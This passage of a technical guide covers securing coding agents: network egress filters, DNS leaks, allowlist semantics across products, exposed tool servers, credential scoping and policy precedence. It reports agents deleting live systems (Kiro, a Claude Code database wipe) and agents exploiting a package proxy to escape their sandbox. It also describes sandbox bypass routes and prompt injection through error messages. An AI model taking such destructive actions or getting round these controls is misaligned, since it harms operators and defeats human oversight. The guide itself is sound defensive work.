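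A proxy compares the requested host name instead, so it can tell apart two sites at one address. Unless it decrypts the traffic, it can't check which page or repository the program requests, and it has to rely on the host name the program supplied. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted hosts. Docker's sandbox for agents decrypts traffic and re-encrypts it with its own certificate, according to Docker's *Network policies*. Some programs reject that certificate. An operator can exempt the hosts those programs contact, but the proxy can then check only the host name and port for those hosts.

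The third method is to remove every network path except the one through the proxy. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network environment whose only connection is a relay to the proxy. Otherwise, programs can easily bypass the proxy, even by accident, because its address is usually set in environment variables that they don't have to use. With the other paths removed, a program that doesn't use these variables can't connect at all. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail for this reason, even when the host is on the allowlist. Anthropic's remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which also exempts it from the network filter.

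| Method | What it checks | What it misses | Typical misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Address, port and protocol | Host name and content | A wide address range, added after a site moved |
| Proxy without decryption | Requested host name and port | Page, content, and whether the host name is genuine | A direct route left open beside the proxy |
| Proxy with decryption | Also the full web address and type of request | Traffic to exempted hosts | A broad exemption for one awkward program |
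| No network path | Nothing, since no traffic leaves | Tools that run outside the boundary | A tool server left outside it |

Operators can combine these methods. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a sample deployment for coding agents on Amazon Web Services. The deployment permits only encrypted web traffic, looks up only approved domains, and keeps traffic to Amazon's own services on Amazon's network. If an operator leaves the lookup filter in observation mode instead of switching it to enforcement mode, it logs lookups of unapproved domains but doesn't block them. Even in enforcement mode, the filter doesn't stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address.

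### DNS and private addresses

A DNS query can carry data out of a sandbox, because the name being looked up is text that is sent to whichever server answers for that domain. A sandbox that blocks every connection but resolves any name can therefore still leak data.

The Sandbox Mode setting in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service in which agents run Python code, had this gap. The security firm BeyondTrust (2026) reported it to Amazon, which rolled back a first fix in November 2025 and decided in December to change the documentation instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that Amazon regarded the behaviour as intended. Amazon nevertheless closed the DNS route on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. AWS's compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* fails any custom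 interpreter set to either PUBLIC or SANDBOX, though an operator could reasonably have chosen Sandbox Mode for its name.

Private addresses need separate rules because a filter designed to keep an agent off the internet may leave the internal network open, or the reverse. The production database is at a private address, and so is the metadata service on many cloud machines, which can give the machine's temporary credentials to any program that requests them. In March 2026, Docker's default policy blocked private addresses and allowed the whole internet. This suits a hobbyist protecting a home network, but the build-repair agent needs almost the opposite.

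An allowed host name can also resolve to an internal address, through a mistake or because someone else controls the name. By default, Codex blocks any host name that resolves to a private address, even if the name is on the allowlist. Claude Code refuses names that resolve only to the machine itself or to the metadata service, but connects to an allowed host in a private range. Docker skips its address check for hosts that the operator has explicitly allowed.

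The firm's package mirror has a private address, so the same entry would work in Claude Code but fail in Codex. The quickest fix in Codex is to set `allow_local_binding` to `true`, but this opens far more local and private addresses than one mirror requires. OpenAI instead recommends an exception for the exact address.

A DNS answer can also change between the check and the connection, a problem known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises operators who expect hostile DNS to filter at a lower layer too. Claude Code skips its address check for traffic it sends through a company's own proxy, so that proxy has to block internal addresses itself.

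### Settings that are easy to misread

Of Codex's two network switches, only `network_proxy` applies the domain rules, and it is off by default.

| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | No network; the proxy setting does nothing |
| On | Off | **Unrestricted outbound connections** |
| On | On | Only the destinations that the policy allows |

The middle row is dangerous because the settings file may still contain a list of domains, and a reviewer who overlooks the switch above it will think the network is restricted. Web search has a separate setting. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains, so an agent whose commands have no network access can still read text from the web.

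Domain patterns vary as well. The table compares Codex and Docker with the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent, as GitHub describes it.

| Entry | Codex | Docker | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | That host only | That host only | That host and all its subdomains |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains only | Subdomains only | Not needed |
| `**.example.com` | The host and its subdomains | Not documented | Not needed |
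| `*` | Every public host not denied | Every host without a more specific rule | Not documented |

If a firm copies the allowlist entry `example.com` from Codex to Copilot, the agent can reach every subdomain, including any that host other people's pages. Copying the entry from Copilot to Codex blocks the subdomains and breaks builds that need them, so someone notices. Copilot also accepts full URLs, which can limit the agent to one project's directory on a shared server.

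The products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. If a firm blocks `*.example.com` and allows `api.example.com`, Codex blocks `api.example.com` because a deny rule always wins, while Docker allows it because the more specific rule wins.

Docker's names for its two network modes are the reverse of what most security staff expect. Its "allowlist mode" allows everything except listed destinations, so an administrator who asks a colleague to use it may get an open network. Its "denylist mode" blocks everything except listed destinations.

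Claude Code can allow more hosts without anyone editing its list of allowed hosts. If a developer approves a new host and chooses not to be asked again, the host stays allowed in later sessions. A rule that lets the WebFetch tool read a site also lets sandboxed commands connect to it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, commands can reach any host that isn't explicitly denied. An administrator can prevent all three by setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which limits the list to centrally deployed entries and blocks other hosts without a prompt.

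If an administrator turns on the Codex equivalent, `managed_allowed_domains_only`, without supplying any domains, OpenAI says the entries that users added stop working. This fails closed, so the administrator will find out about the mistake.

### An empty list that allowed everything

In autumn 2025, Claude Code's strictest network setting, an empty list of allowed domains, did not restrict network access. Anthropic's documentation for its sandbox runtime said that an empty list meant no network access, but a researcher who had configured one reported in the blog post *allowedDomains* that sandboxed commands could connect to any server on the internet.

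GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a database of known flaws, describes a bug in the sandbox's logic that left the network restriction unenforced when the policy listed no allowed domains. By that account, listing one harmless domain would have been safer than listing none, and the firms that had asked for the least access were the most likely to be exposed.

The fault lasted from October 20, when the sandbox became generally available, to November 26, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The release notes for version 2.0.55, which fixed it, mentioned a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" but did not mention security. Anthropic registered the flaw under the runtime library instead of Claude Code, so a customer who searched for Claude Code flaws could have missed it.

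The researcher considered the flaw critical, but its official severity score was 2.3 out of 10. The score is based on the assumption that an attacker already has high privileges on the machine. That assumption is a poor one for coding agents, because they routinely install and run code from strangers.

This was a vulnerability, since the software did something its documentation ruled out, but the configuration looked correct to the operator. A reviewer comparing the settings file with the documentation would have approved it. Only an attempted connection from inside the sandbox would have exposed the fault, as with Anthropic's own open test networks.

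### What an allowed service adds

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that people judging an allowlist entry should consider what the service at the other end can do and reach, in addition to the usual concern of what data could leave through that entry.

Some of this reach comes from the service's ordinary functions, since git hosts and public package registries accept uploads as well as downloads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option for Codex's cloud version that permits only the request types meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a read request can still carry some data in its URL.

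Allowing `github.com` also lets the agent read any public repository there, including one that an attacker has filled with instructions. Anthropic and Docker both warn that data can also leave through such broad domains. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset contains about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. It is a convenient starting point for a small team that uses many languages, but a firm with its own mirror needs very few of its domains.

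The service may also have a weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting the package proxy, which was the only service on their allowlist and had the internet access that their sandbox lacked. In general, an agent that takes over a service gains all of that service's connections. To assess an allowlist entry, the firm therefore has to list what that server can contact, then what those servers can contact, and so on until it reaches systems it is willing to expose.

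GitLab recommends four measures for package proxies, which also suit the firm's mirror:

- Block the routes that a build never uses, such as administration and the renewal of access tokens.
- Let the mirror contact only the registries it copies from.
- Watch for unusual traffic. Builds make short connections and small downloads, so a long connection or a large upload stands out.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

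The second measure probably helps most, because it still helps when someone finds a new flaw in the mirror's software, but it can't protect against a weakness in the filter itself. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let agents send data outside approved networks, and that Vercel did not yet have a fix.

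### Agents and tool servers that accept outside connections

Egress rules restrict outgoing connections but not incoming ones. Some agents have a control page where their owner gives them instructions, and tool servers accept requests from agents over the network. If either is reachable from the internet without a login, a stranger can use whatever access the agent or tool server has.

A single address in the settings often exposes an agent to the network. A program that listens on the loopback address accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on `0.0.0.0` accepts them on every network the machine has joined. Sources disagree about OpenClaw's default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes it as listening locally, but the security company SecurityScorecard, cited by Techzine, found that it listened on every network. A firm using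 OpenClaw should check which address its running copy listens on instead of relying on either source.

Counts of exposed OpenClaw control pages depend heavily on the method. Censys searched for the page's title and found 21,639 on January 31, 2026. SecurityScorecard first found 24,034 by title, then 40,214 by matching the page's icon. Installations were growing during its search, so the change of method does not explain the whole increase. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 for March 31, after exposure had fallen from its February peak.

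These are counts of reachable pages, and Censys noted that most still required an access token, so the number open without one was probably much smaller. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks, describes a case in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces in January. It classifies the case as leading to stolen credentials and command execution.

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that a 2025 search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected machines, found 1,862 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Researchers checked 119 of the servers by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 MCP servers with no authorisation.

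Larger studies followed in 2026. Censys, in *MCP Servers on the Internet*, read the lists of tools that servers offered but didn't run any of the tools. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took candidate servers from two search engines and kept those that answered the protocol's opening message correctly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources and also tested how the servers behaved. The cloud security company Wiz, in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, called some of the tools it found, but none that could change data.

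| Study | Servers found | Main result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, April | 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses | 687 appeared to offer control of a system, such as running commands | Inferred from tool names; some servers are decoys |
| Zhou and colleagues, published in May | 7,973 live, from 28,715 candidates | 40.55% had no authentication | Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations |
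| Padilla, July | 640 confirmed, 414 tested | 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard login system | A server without OAuth may still require a key |
| Wiz, 2026 | At least one exposed in about 1 in 6 cloud environments that use MCP | About 42% of exposed servers returned real data; about 10% exposed a sensitive system | Some allow anonymous access on purpose |

The 91.8% and 40.55% figures measure different things. Zhou and colleagues found that another 29% of servers used a fixed key or token, so about 70% of their sample lacked OAuth. The remaining gap between 70% and 91.8% may come from which servers each study sampled. Padilla's sample was also unstable, since 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run were gone three days later. Censys's count passed 21,000 by May 6, but Censys had started collecting on April 24, so some of that growth came from a new scan finding servers that already existed.

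Zhou and colleagues found a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal, with more than 5,000 records open to anyone who connected. According to Wiz, a server that exposes a database this way goes unnoticed because it uses its own stored credential for every request, so a stranger's query looks the same as a legitimate one in the database's logs. Requiring a login helps, but the login must be sound. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

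The build-repair agent needs no incoming connections, so the firm can block them all. On developers' Macs, it should leave Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` off, because that setting lets a sandboxed command accept connections from other machines if the command listens on an address other than loopback. Staff who need to open an agent's control page remotely should use an encrypted tunnel. Any tool server that must be public should require a login before it runs a tool, even if anyone can view its list of tools.

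### How much network the agent needs

| Arrangement | Work it permits | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open network | Anything, including research on unfamiliar sites | Data can go anywhere, and instructions can come from anywhere |
| Filtered proxy to public sites | Installing public packages, reading selected documentation | Uploads to allowed sites, hostile content on them, flaws in the filter |
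| Internal package mirror | Installing the packages that the mirror holds | Malicious packages that the mirror has copied; weaknesses in the mirror |
| No network | Editing and testing with libraries already present | Harm inside the runtime, and through files the agent leaves behind |

Codex's cloud version is a compromise between the last two options. A setup phase downloads libraries with full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI also removes the secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts. This approach works well when the required libraries are known in advance. The build-repair agent often has to add or change a library during a repair, so it would keep failing and needing another setup run.

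The agent works unattended and reads text from strangers, so the internal mirror suits it best, even though an open network would save the firm from maintaining a mirror. A filtered proxy to the public registries is a reasonable second choice for a smaller firm.

### An egress policy for the build-repair agent

The firm originally listed two destinations, but the agent can't work without a third, the vendor's model service. Docker likewise notes that one of its own sample policies would cut the agent off from its model. Only Claude Code itself has to contact the model service, so the filter around the virtual machine can allow access while the inner sandbox blocks it for the commands the agent runs.

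| Traffic | Filter around the virtual machine | Inner sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, port 443 | Allow | Allow |
| Git host, port 443 | Allow | Allow |
| Vendor's model service, port 443 | Allow | Refuse |
| DNS | Only the firm's own server, which answers only for these three names | No direct lookups |
| Production database, cloud metadata service, other internal addresses | Refuse | Refuse |
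| Everything else, over IPv4 or IPv6 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Incoming connections | Refuse | Refuse |

The mirror and git host have fixed internal addresses, so a firewall can allow traffic to them by address. The model service is a public site whose addresses may change, so the firm should route that traffic through a proxy that checks the host name. Neither the firewall nor the proxy can restrict the agent to one repository on the git host, so that limit has to be set in the agent's credential.

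For the inner sandbox, the platform team adds these lines to its managed settings, with the firm's real host names:

```json
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["WebFetch", "WebSearch"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.example.com:443", "git.example.com:443"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

The deny rules are necessary because the two web tools run outside the sandbox, so its domain list doesn't apply to them. The entries include port numbers because an entry without one opens every port on that host. Setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly` also prevents a repository from substituting its own proxy, where Claude Code's domain rules would not apply.

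If the firm later moves the agent to Kubernetes, it will have to rewrite the outer filter as a network policy and confirm that the cluster enforces it, because some clusters accept these policies without enforcing them. In either environment, the network team should have the agent try to reach a blocked address before it makes its first repair.

Eventually the mirror will lack a library that a build needs. The standing instructions should tell the agent to stop and name the missing package instead of looking for another way to get it. The team that runs the mirror should then handle the request within a few hours, because if it takes a week, developers will start asking for an exception to the filter.

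## Limiting the agent's identity and credentials

The egress policy lets the build-repair agent connect to the git host. The host then permits or refuses each request based on the credential sent with it. If that credential belongs to a developer who has permission to delete repositories, the agent can delete one without breaching any control. The sandbox still confines the process, the filter allows a listed host, and the host carries out a valid request from a valid account.

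### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent on a developer's laptop has ambient authority, the access a program inherits from the environment it runs in. When the agent runs `git push`, git finds the developer's stored login and sends it, even though the command doesn't mention it. Nothing checks whether the task requires that login. Cloud command-line tools and many database clients work the same way.

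Ordinary programs such as text editors also have the developer's access, but they do much the same thing every day. An agent's next command depends on what it has just read, so a stranger who can get text in front of the agent may be able to control how it uses that access. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy.

The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory. Staff had therefore let it write to any file there, and the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it because it had permission to write there.

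Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The compiler's code was correct until someone added that permission, which covered a whole directory although the compiler needed only one file.

Suppose the build-repair agent uses a developer's login, and an error message from an outside library contains an instruction to copy a settings file from the payments repository into its fix. The git host supplies the file because the developer has access to that repository, even though the library's author doesn't. The agent then puts the file in a branch that many more people can read.

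Tymshare first tried letting the compiler choose between its two authorities for each request, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant access to it. Letting an agent choose would probably work even worse, because text that misleads the model about its task can also mislead it about whose authority to use. A token for a single repository is roughly equivalent to a capability, since it can't open the payments repository even if an error message leads the agent to try.

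### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the account four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

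The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, as AWS normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called this an access control issue, not a problem of AI autonomy.

Amazon then published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that services such as computing, storage and databases were unaffected. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its duration or mention a deletion.

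The two sides also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times reported that it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in another part of Amazon.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. The Decoder thinks the timing of these measures fits poorly with an explanation that blames only the user. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) quotes Kashif Nazir of the software company Cloudhouse, who says that agents are getting permissions "no one properly thought through". LeadDev accepts, however,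 that Amazon's explanation is probably technically right.

Both explanations start from permissions that were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But an engineer repairing a cost-reporting tool would probably hesitate before deleting the live system, and an agent may not. A role that has been safe for years with careful staff can therefore be too broad for an agent. Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this helps only if someone leaves the prompts on and reads them. A role without the right to delete live environments would have prevented the deletion even if the prompts were off or ignored.

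Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. Instead of cleaning up duplicates, it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and wrote that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish. His access evidently covered the live system as well as the duplicates. If the agent had used a credential limited to the duplicates, its attempt to delete the live system would have failed with an error.

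### Choosing an account and a credential

An operator has to decide whose account the agent uses, how long its credential lasts, and whether the agent can read the secret itself.

| Choice | What it costs | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|
| User's own account | Nothing to set up, but the agent stops working when the person leaves | Everything that person can reach |
| Shared service account | One account to run, whose permissions grow as teams add agents | Everything that any of the agents needs |
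| Separate identity for each agent | An account, an owner and regular reviews for every agent | One agent's access |
| Long-lived key | Very little until someone has to replace it | Access until someone notices and revokes the key |
| Short-lived token | A service that issues tokens, and renewals for long jobs | Access for minutes or hours |
| Secret that the agent can read | Nothing; tools work as usual | The secret, which may work from other machines |
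| Secret added by a proxy | A proxy to maintain, which usually has to decrypt traffic | No secret from the runtime, though the agent can still misuse the access while it runs |

Agents usually start out using a developer's own account because its credentials are already on the laptop. Apart from the account's broad access, the main drawback is that the git host records everything the agent does under the developer's name. After an incident, someone has to use other evidence to work out which pushes the developer made.

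An agent that uses a shared service account no longer acts under a developer's name, but it often has broader access. If one team's agent needs the payments repository and another's needs the web shop, the shared account gives both agents access to both. Goel describes how this can also widen the access of the people who use an agent. A developer who can't open a repository directly can ask a company-wide agent to fetch it, and the agent's enterprise credential will allow it. Anyone who takes over that developer's account can do the same.

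Each copy of a shared key adds to the risk. Suppose the hypothetical firm put one key on all 500 developer machines, and each copy had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. Replacing the key would interrupt every agent that uses it.

Giving each agent a separate identity avoids most of this, but someone has to create each account, list the access the agent needs and remove any it no longer uses. A firm with three agents can do this by hand, but a firm with 300 needs software and will probably still end up with some accounts that nobody owns.

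A fourth arrangement, the on-behalf-of token, is often better for an agent that serves many people. The agent acts for the person who made the request and can't exceed that person's permissions. Goel considers this a principled limit, and it keeps the records accurate. But it requires a system for managing tokens, and narrow permissions can complicate people's work. Unless the operator narrows the token further, the agent can also do everything the person can, including deleting a live environment if the person is a developer with that right.

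The lifetime of a credential limits how long a thief can use it. A key that lasts 90 days and leaks at a random moment remains valid for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes help a great deal when a secret ends up in a log that someone finds a week later, but much less against an automated attack, which may need only seconds. They also do little while an attacker controls a running agent that can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

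The service that issues the short-lived tokens often has a long-lived key of its own, which the firm should keep well away from the agent. Some platforms can avoid a stored key by confirming a running program's identity to an identity service, which then issues a temporary credential. Microsoft offers "federated identity credentials" for agents and says they remove the need for persistent secrets and certificates.

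The agent also needs a login for its own model service. OpenAI keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for secrets, rather than in an ordinary file. It requires its staff to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace. Otherwise, a developer could use a personal account, and the agent's activity would be missing from the company's compliance logs.

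### Keeping secrets out of the runtime

The agent can receive secrets that nobody meant to give it. Goel gives the example of a build tool that fails and prints an error log containing access keys. The build-repair agent's main job is to read failed build logs, so the firm should remove secrets from those logs before the agent receives them. Filtering will miss some secrets, so it is better to keep keys out of the build where possible.

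Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting covers secrets that are already on the machine. An operator lists credential files and environment variables there and gives each a mode. In `deny` mode, sandboxed commands can't read the listed files, and Claude Code removes the listed variables before a command starts. According to Anthropic, if an administrator lists at least one file in `deny` mode in the managed settings, developers also can't turn off the sandbox's file isolation.

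Like the sandbox's other limits, this protection doesn't cover the Read tool or tool servers on the developer's machine. An operator can easily overlook a tool server because its credential is usually stored in a separate settings file.

Hiding a credential also prevents its legitimate use. If git can't read the login for the git host, it can't fetch private code. A proxy outside the sandbox solves this. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the login, and forwards the request to the git host. Someone who copies every file and variable in the runtime still doesn't get the login.

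The proxy can itself become a confused deputy. If it adds the firm's credential to every request for the git host, the agent can do anything that credential allows without ever reading it. The proxy should therefore check which repository each request targets and whether the request would change anything. Its credential should also be narrow, in case those checks have a gap. Since the proxy may hold secrets for many agents, the firm has to guard it more carefully than it guards any single runtime.

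### Changes that run with the pipeline's rights

A build pipeline automatically compiles, tests and often releases software when someone changes the code. It may hold credentials that the agent lacks, such as a key for publishing packages or deploying to production. Goel calls pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms because an agent in a sandboxed container can start work that runs elsewhere with broader rights.

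At the hypothetical firm, the pipeline might run the tests on every new branch. If the agent changes a test script and the change reaches the git host on a repair branch, the pipeline runs the new script with its own credentials before anyone has looked at the change. Human review protects the main branch but comes too late to protect the pipeline's secrets. In Goel's small experiment, pipeline scripts sent out secrets in all ten runs that had no protections.

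The firm can close this gap with ordinary pipeline settings:

- Tests on the agent's branches run without publishing or deployment keys, and with the same network limits as the agent.
- The files that define the pipeline come from the main branch, so a change on a repair branch has no effect until someone merges it.
- Deployment starts only from the main branch, after a person has approved the change.
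- The agent's identity can't approve changes or start other pipelines.

The first setting slows testing, because tests that need a key for a live service can't run until a reviewer has read the change and started them by hand. On a busy day, people will ask to have the key back in the automatic tests. A reasonable compromise is to give those tests a key for a test service that holds only invented data.

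In unattended repairs, the firm's own pipeline uses a credential with write access to the repository to push the agent's finished branch. That step should take the changed source files and run nothing from the agent's working copy. Otherwise, the agent could leave behind a script that the pipeline would then run with write access.

### Business agents that use their maker's access

Staff outside engineering also build agents, often with tools that require little or no code. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent (the maker) can connect it to company systems through their own account. The agent then uses the maker's credentials for everyone who talks to it. If a payroll officer builds an agent to answer questions about holidays and connects it to the payroll system this way, a colleague may be able to get someone else's salary from it, because the request reaches the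 payroll system from the payroll officer's account.

In February, Microsoft (2026) listed this arrangement among ten common agent misconfigurations. Several others make it worse, such as sharing agents with the whole organisation or switching off the requirement to sign in. Unused agents can keep their maker's access, and some agents stay in service after their owner has left the company. In Microsoft's example, a support team member connects a help desk agent to an internal database and decides that it doesn't need authentication because only employees will use it. That agent has more than half of the ten faults. Microsoft says security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates an agent like this.

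Microsoft isn't entirely consistent about the default. It says in its February list that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials unless the maker changes this, which triggers a warning, but also that certain tools use the maker's credentials by default. Administrators should check each agent's tools instead of assuming that they all use the safer setting.

An administrator can block maker credentials for a whole environment, the container in which Copilot Studio keeps a group of agents. According to a Microsoft notice republished by the IT services company itelio, the block would become generally available on August 25, 2026, and would be off by default. Once it's on, every user has to sign in to the connected service, and the agent can do only what that user's account permits. Microsoft warns that the change takes effect immediately for all existing agents in the environment.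 Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because no user is present to sign in.

A company that turns on the block everywhere could therefore break its nightly reports and face pressure to remove it. It would do better to find the scheduled agents first and move them to a separate environment, where each agent gets narrow access and few people can change it. The agents that staff talk to can then use end-user credentials.

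A separate setting controls how users sign in to the agent itself. In June 2026, Microsoft described a preview control that lets administrators decide which sign-in methods makers may choose, including an option that requires a Microsoft login. Requiring a login keeps strangers out, but it wouldn't stop a colleague from asking the payroll agent about salaries.

Makers also paste access keys into an agent's instructions or actions while testing and forget to remove them. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can then copy the key, and the company's schedule for replacing keys doesn't cover it. Microsoft recommends storing keys in its Azure Key Vault service, which supplies them when the agent runs.

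### One repair with two different credentials

Suppose the firm's web shop build breaks and the agent starts repairing it. The developer responsible for the web shop has a company login that gives access to 60 repositories, the package mirror and several cloud services. The firm could give the agent either that login or a token that covers only the `web-shop` repository and expires after one hour.

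| Action | With the developer's login | With the one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the web shop's code | Yes | Yes |
| Push a repair branch | Yes | Yes |
| Push to the main branch | Yes, if the developer may | No, if the host's branch rules exclude the agent |
| Read or change the other 59 repositories | Yes | No |
| Create another access key for later use | Usually | No |
| Publish a package to the mirror | Yes, if the developer may | No |
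| Change or delete cloud services | Yes, if the developer may | No |
| Query the production database | Yes, if the developer may | No |
| Use the access the next day | Yes, until someone revokes it | No |

The network filter around the virtual machine blocks some of the actions in the middle column, including any connection to the production database. But it filters only that machine's traffic. If the developer's login leaks, someone can use it from another machine that has a route to those systems. The row about access keys is easy to overlook, but an intruder who creates a new key may keep access even after the developer changes the password.

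The token takes more work to set up. When a repair begins, the system that starts the virtual machine has to request a token from the git host and pass it to the proxy. The branch restriction usually belongs in the git host's rules, because many tokens can be limited to a repository but not to a branch. If a repair takes 75 minutes, the token expires before the end, and any later request to the git host fails. Issuing a new token when needed is safer than issuing one that lasts two hours.

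For unattended repairs, the firm can restrict the agent's token further, to read-only access, because the pipeline pushes the finished branch. The git host would then refuse a push even from a script that gets around the permission rules.

Even this token exposes everything in the web shop's repository, including its history. If a developer saved the production database's password there and later deleted it, the agent can still find it in an old version. Before issuing the first token, the firm should search the history for passwords and keys and replace any that still work.

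## Delivering the policy and protecting it from change

The hypothetical firm now has settings for its sandbox, permission rules, network access and credentials, but they have no effect until each machine loads them. A machine may have several sources of settings: the vendor's cloud console, the firm's device-management system, a file in a system directory, the repository, and the developer's own files. The product combines these into the effective configuration, and a correct policy can be lost at that stage, often without an error message.

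### How products combine several sources

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code looks for managed settings in the cloud console first, then in the device-management policy, then in a file in a system directory. On Windows, its last resort is a part of the registry that users can edit. By default, it uses the first source that contains any policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. It then adds the developer's settings, the repository's settings and any command-line options, none of which can loosen a managed value.

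These lower levels can still add to a managed list. A developer could keep the `Bash(node *)` rule from the earlier example, because no managed rule forbids it. Setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore every permission rule that isn't in the managed settings.

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration* in June 2026, Codex also ranks the cloud above the device policy and the device policy above the file, but it combines them field by field. Each field takes its value from the highest-ranked source that sets it.

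Suppose an administrator uses the cloud console to stop developers from switching off approvals, while the platform team's file on each laptop requires the sandbox.

| | Claude Code, default method | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud source | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode: "disable"` | `allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]` |
| File on the laptop | `sandbox.enabled: true` | `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]` |
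| Approvals | Developers can't switch them off | Developers can't switch them off |
| Sandbox | **Off, unless the developer turned it on** | On |

Even a cloud setting unrelated to security makes Claude Code skip the platform team's whole file. This happens, for example, if the records team uses the console to set how long Claude Code keeps session transcripts. Claude Code doesn't warn anyone that it has skipped the file.

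A few keys are exceptions, which can make the fault harder to recognise. Claude Code reads `allowManagedDomainsOnly` from every administrator-controlled source and, while that lock is on, combines the lists of permitted domains from those sources. The firm's domain list would therefore stay in force, but Anthropic doesn't include `sandbox.enabled` among the exceptions. With the sandbox off, the list no longer restricts shell commands, and an administrator who checked only the list would think the policy had loaded.

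Since Claude Code version 2.1.242, an administrator can set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source. Claude Code then combines the lists from all administrator-controlled sources and applies the strictest value of each lock. In Codex, the higher source takes precedence even if its value is looser, so a cloud setting that permits full access would override a file that forbids it.

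Merging also has risks. Lower sources can add allow rules to the policy, so Anthropic advises merging only where administrators control every source. If one source supplied the address of a logging server and another supplied the login, the agent might also send the login to the wrong server. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, Claude Code prevents this by treating those settings as a unit. The firm can avoid most of these problems by putting a complete copy of the policy in each source it uses, because either method then gives the same result.

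In Codex, an administrator can also put a policy in the wrong file. Three files in the same directory on Linux and macOS have similar names and very different force, as OpenAI's *Config basics* and the managed configuration guide explain:

| File in `/etc/codex/` | What it contains | Can a developer change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| `config.toml` | Shared defaults | Yes, because the developer's own file outranks it |
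| `managed_config.toml` | Starting values for each launch | Yes, during a session; Codex restores them at the next start |
| `requirements.toml` | Limits on what anyone may choose | No, unless the developer can edit the file |

A sandbox mode in the first file looks like company policy, but it applies only to developers who haven't chosen another.

### Invalid entries

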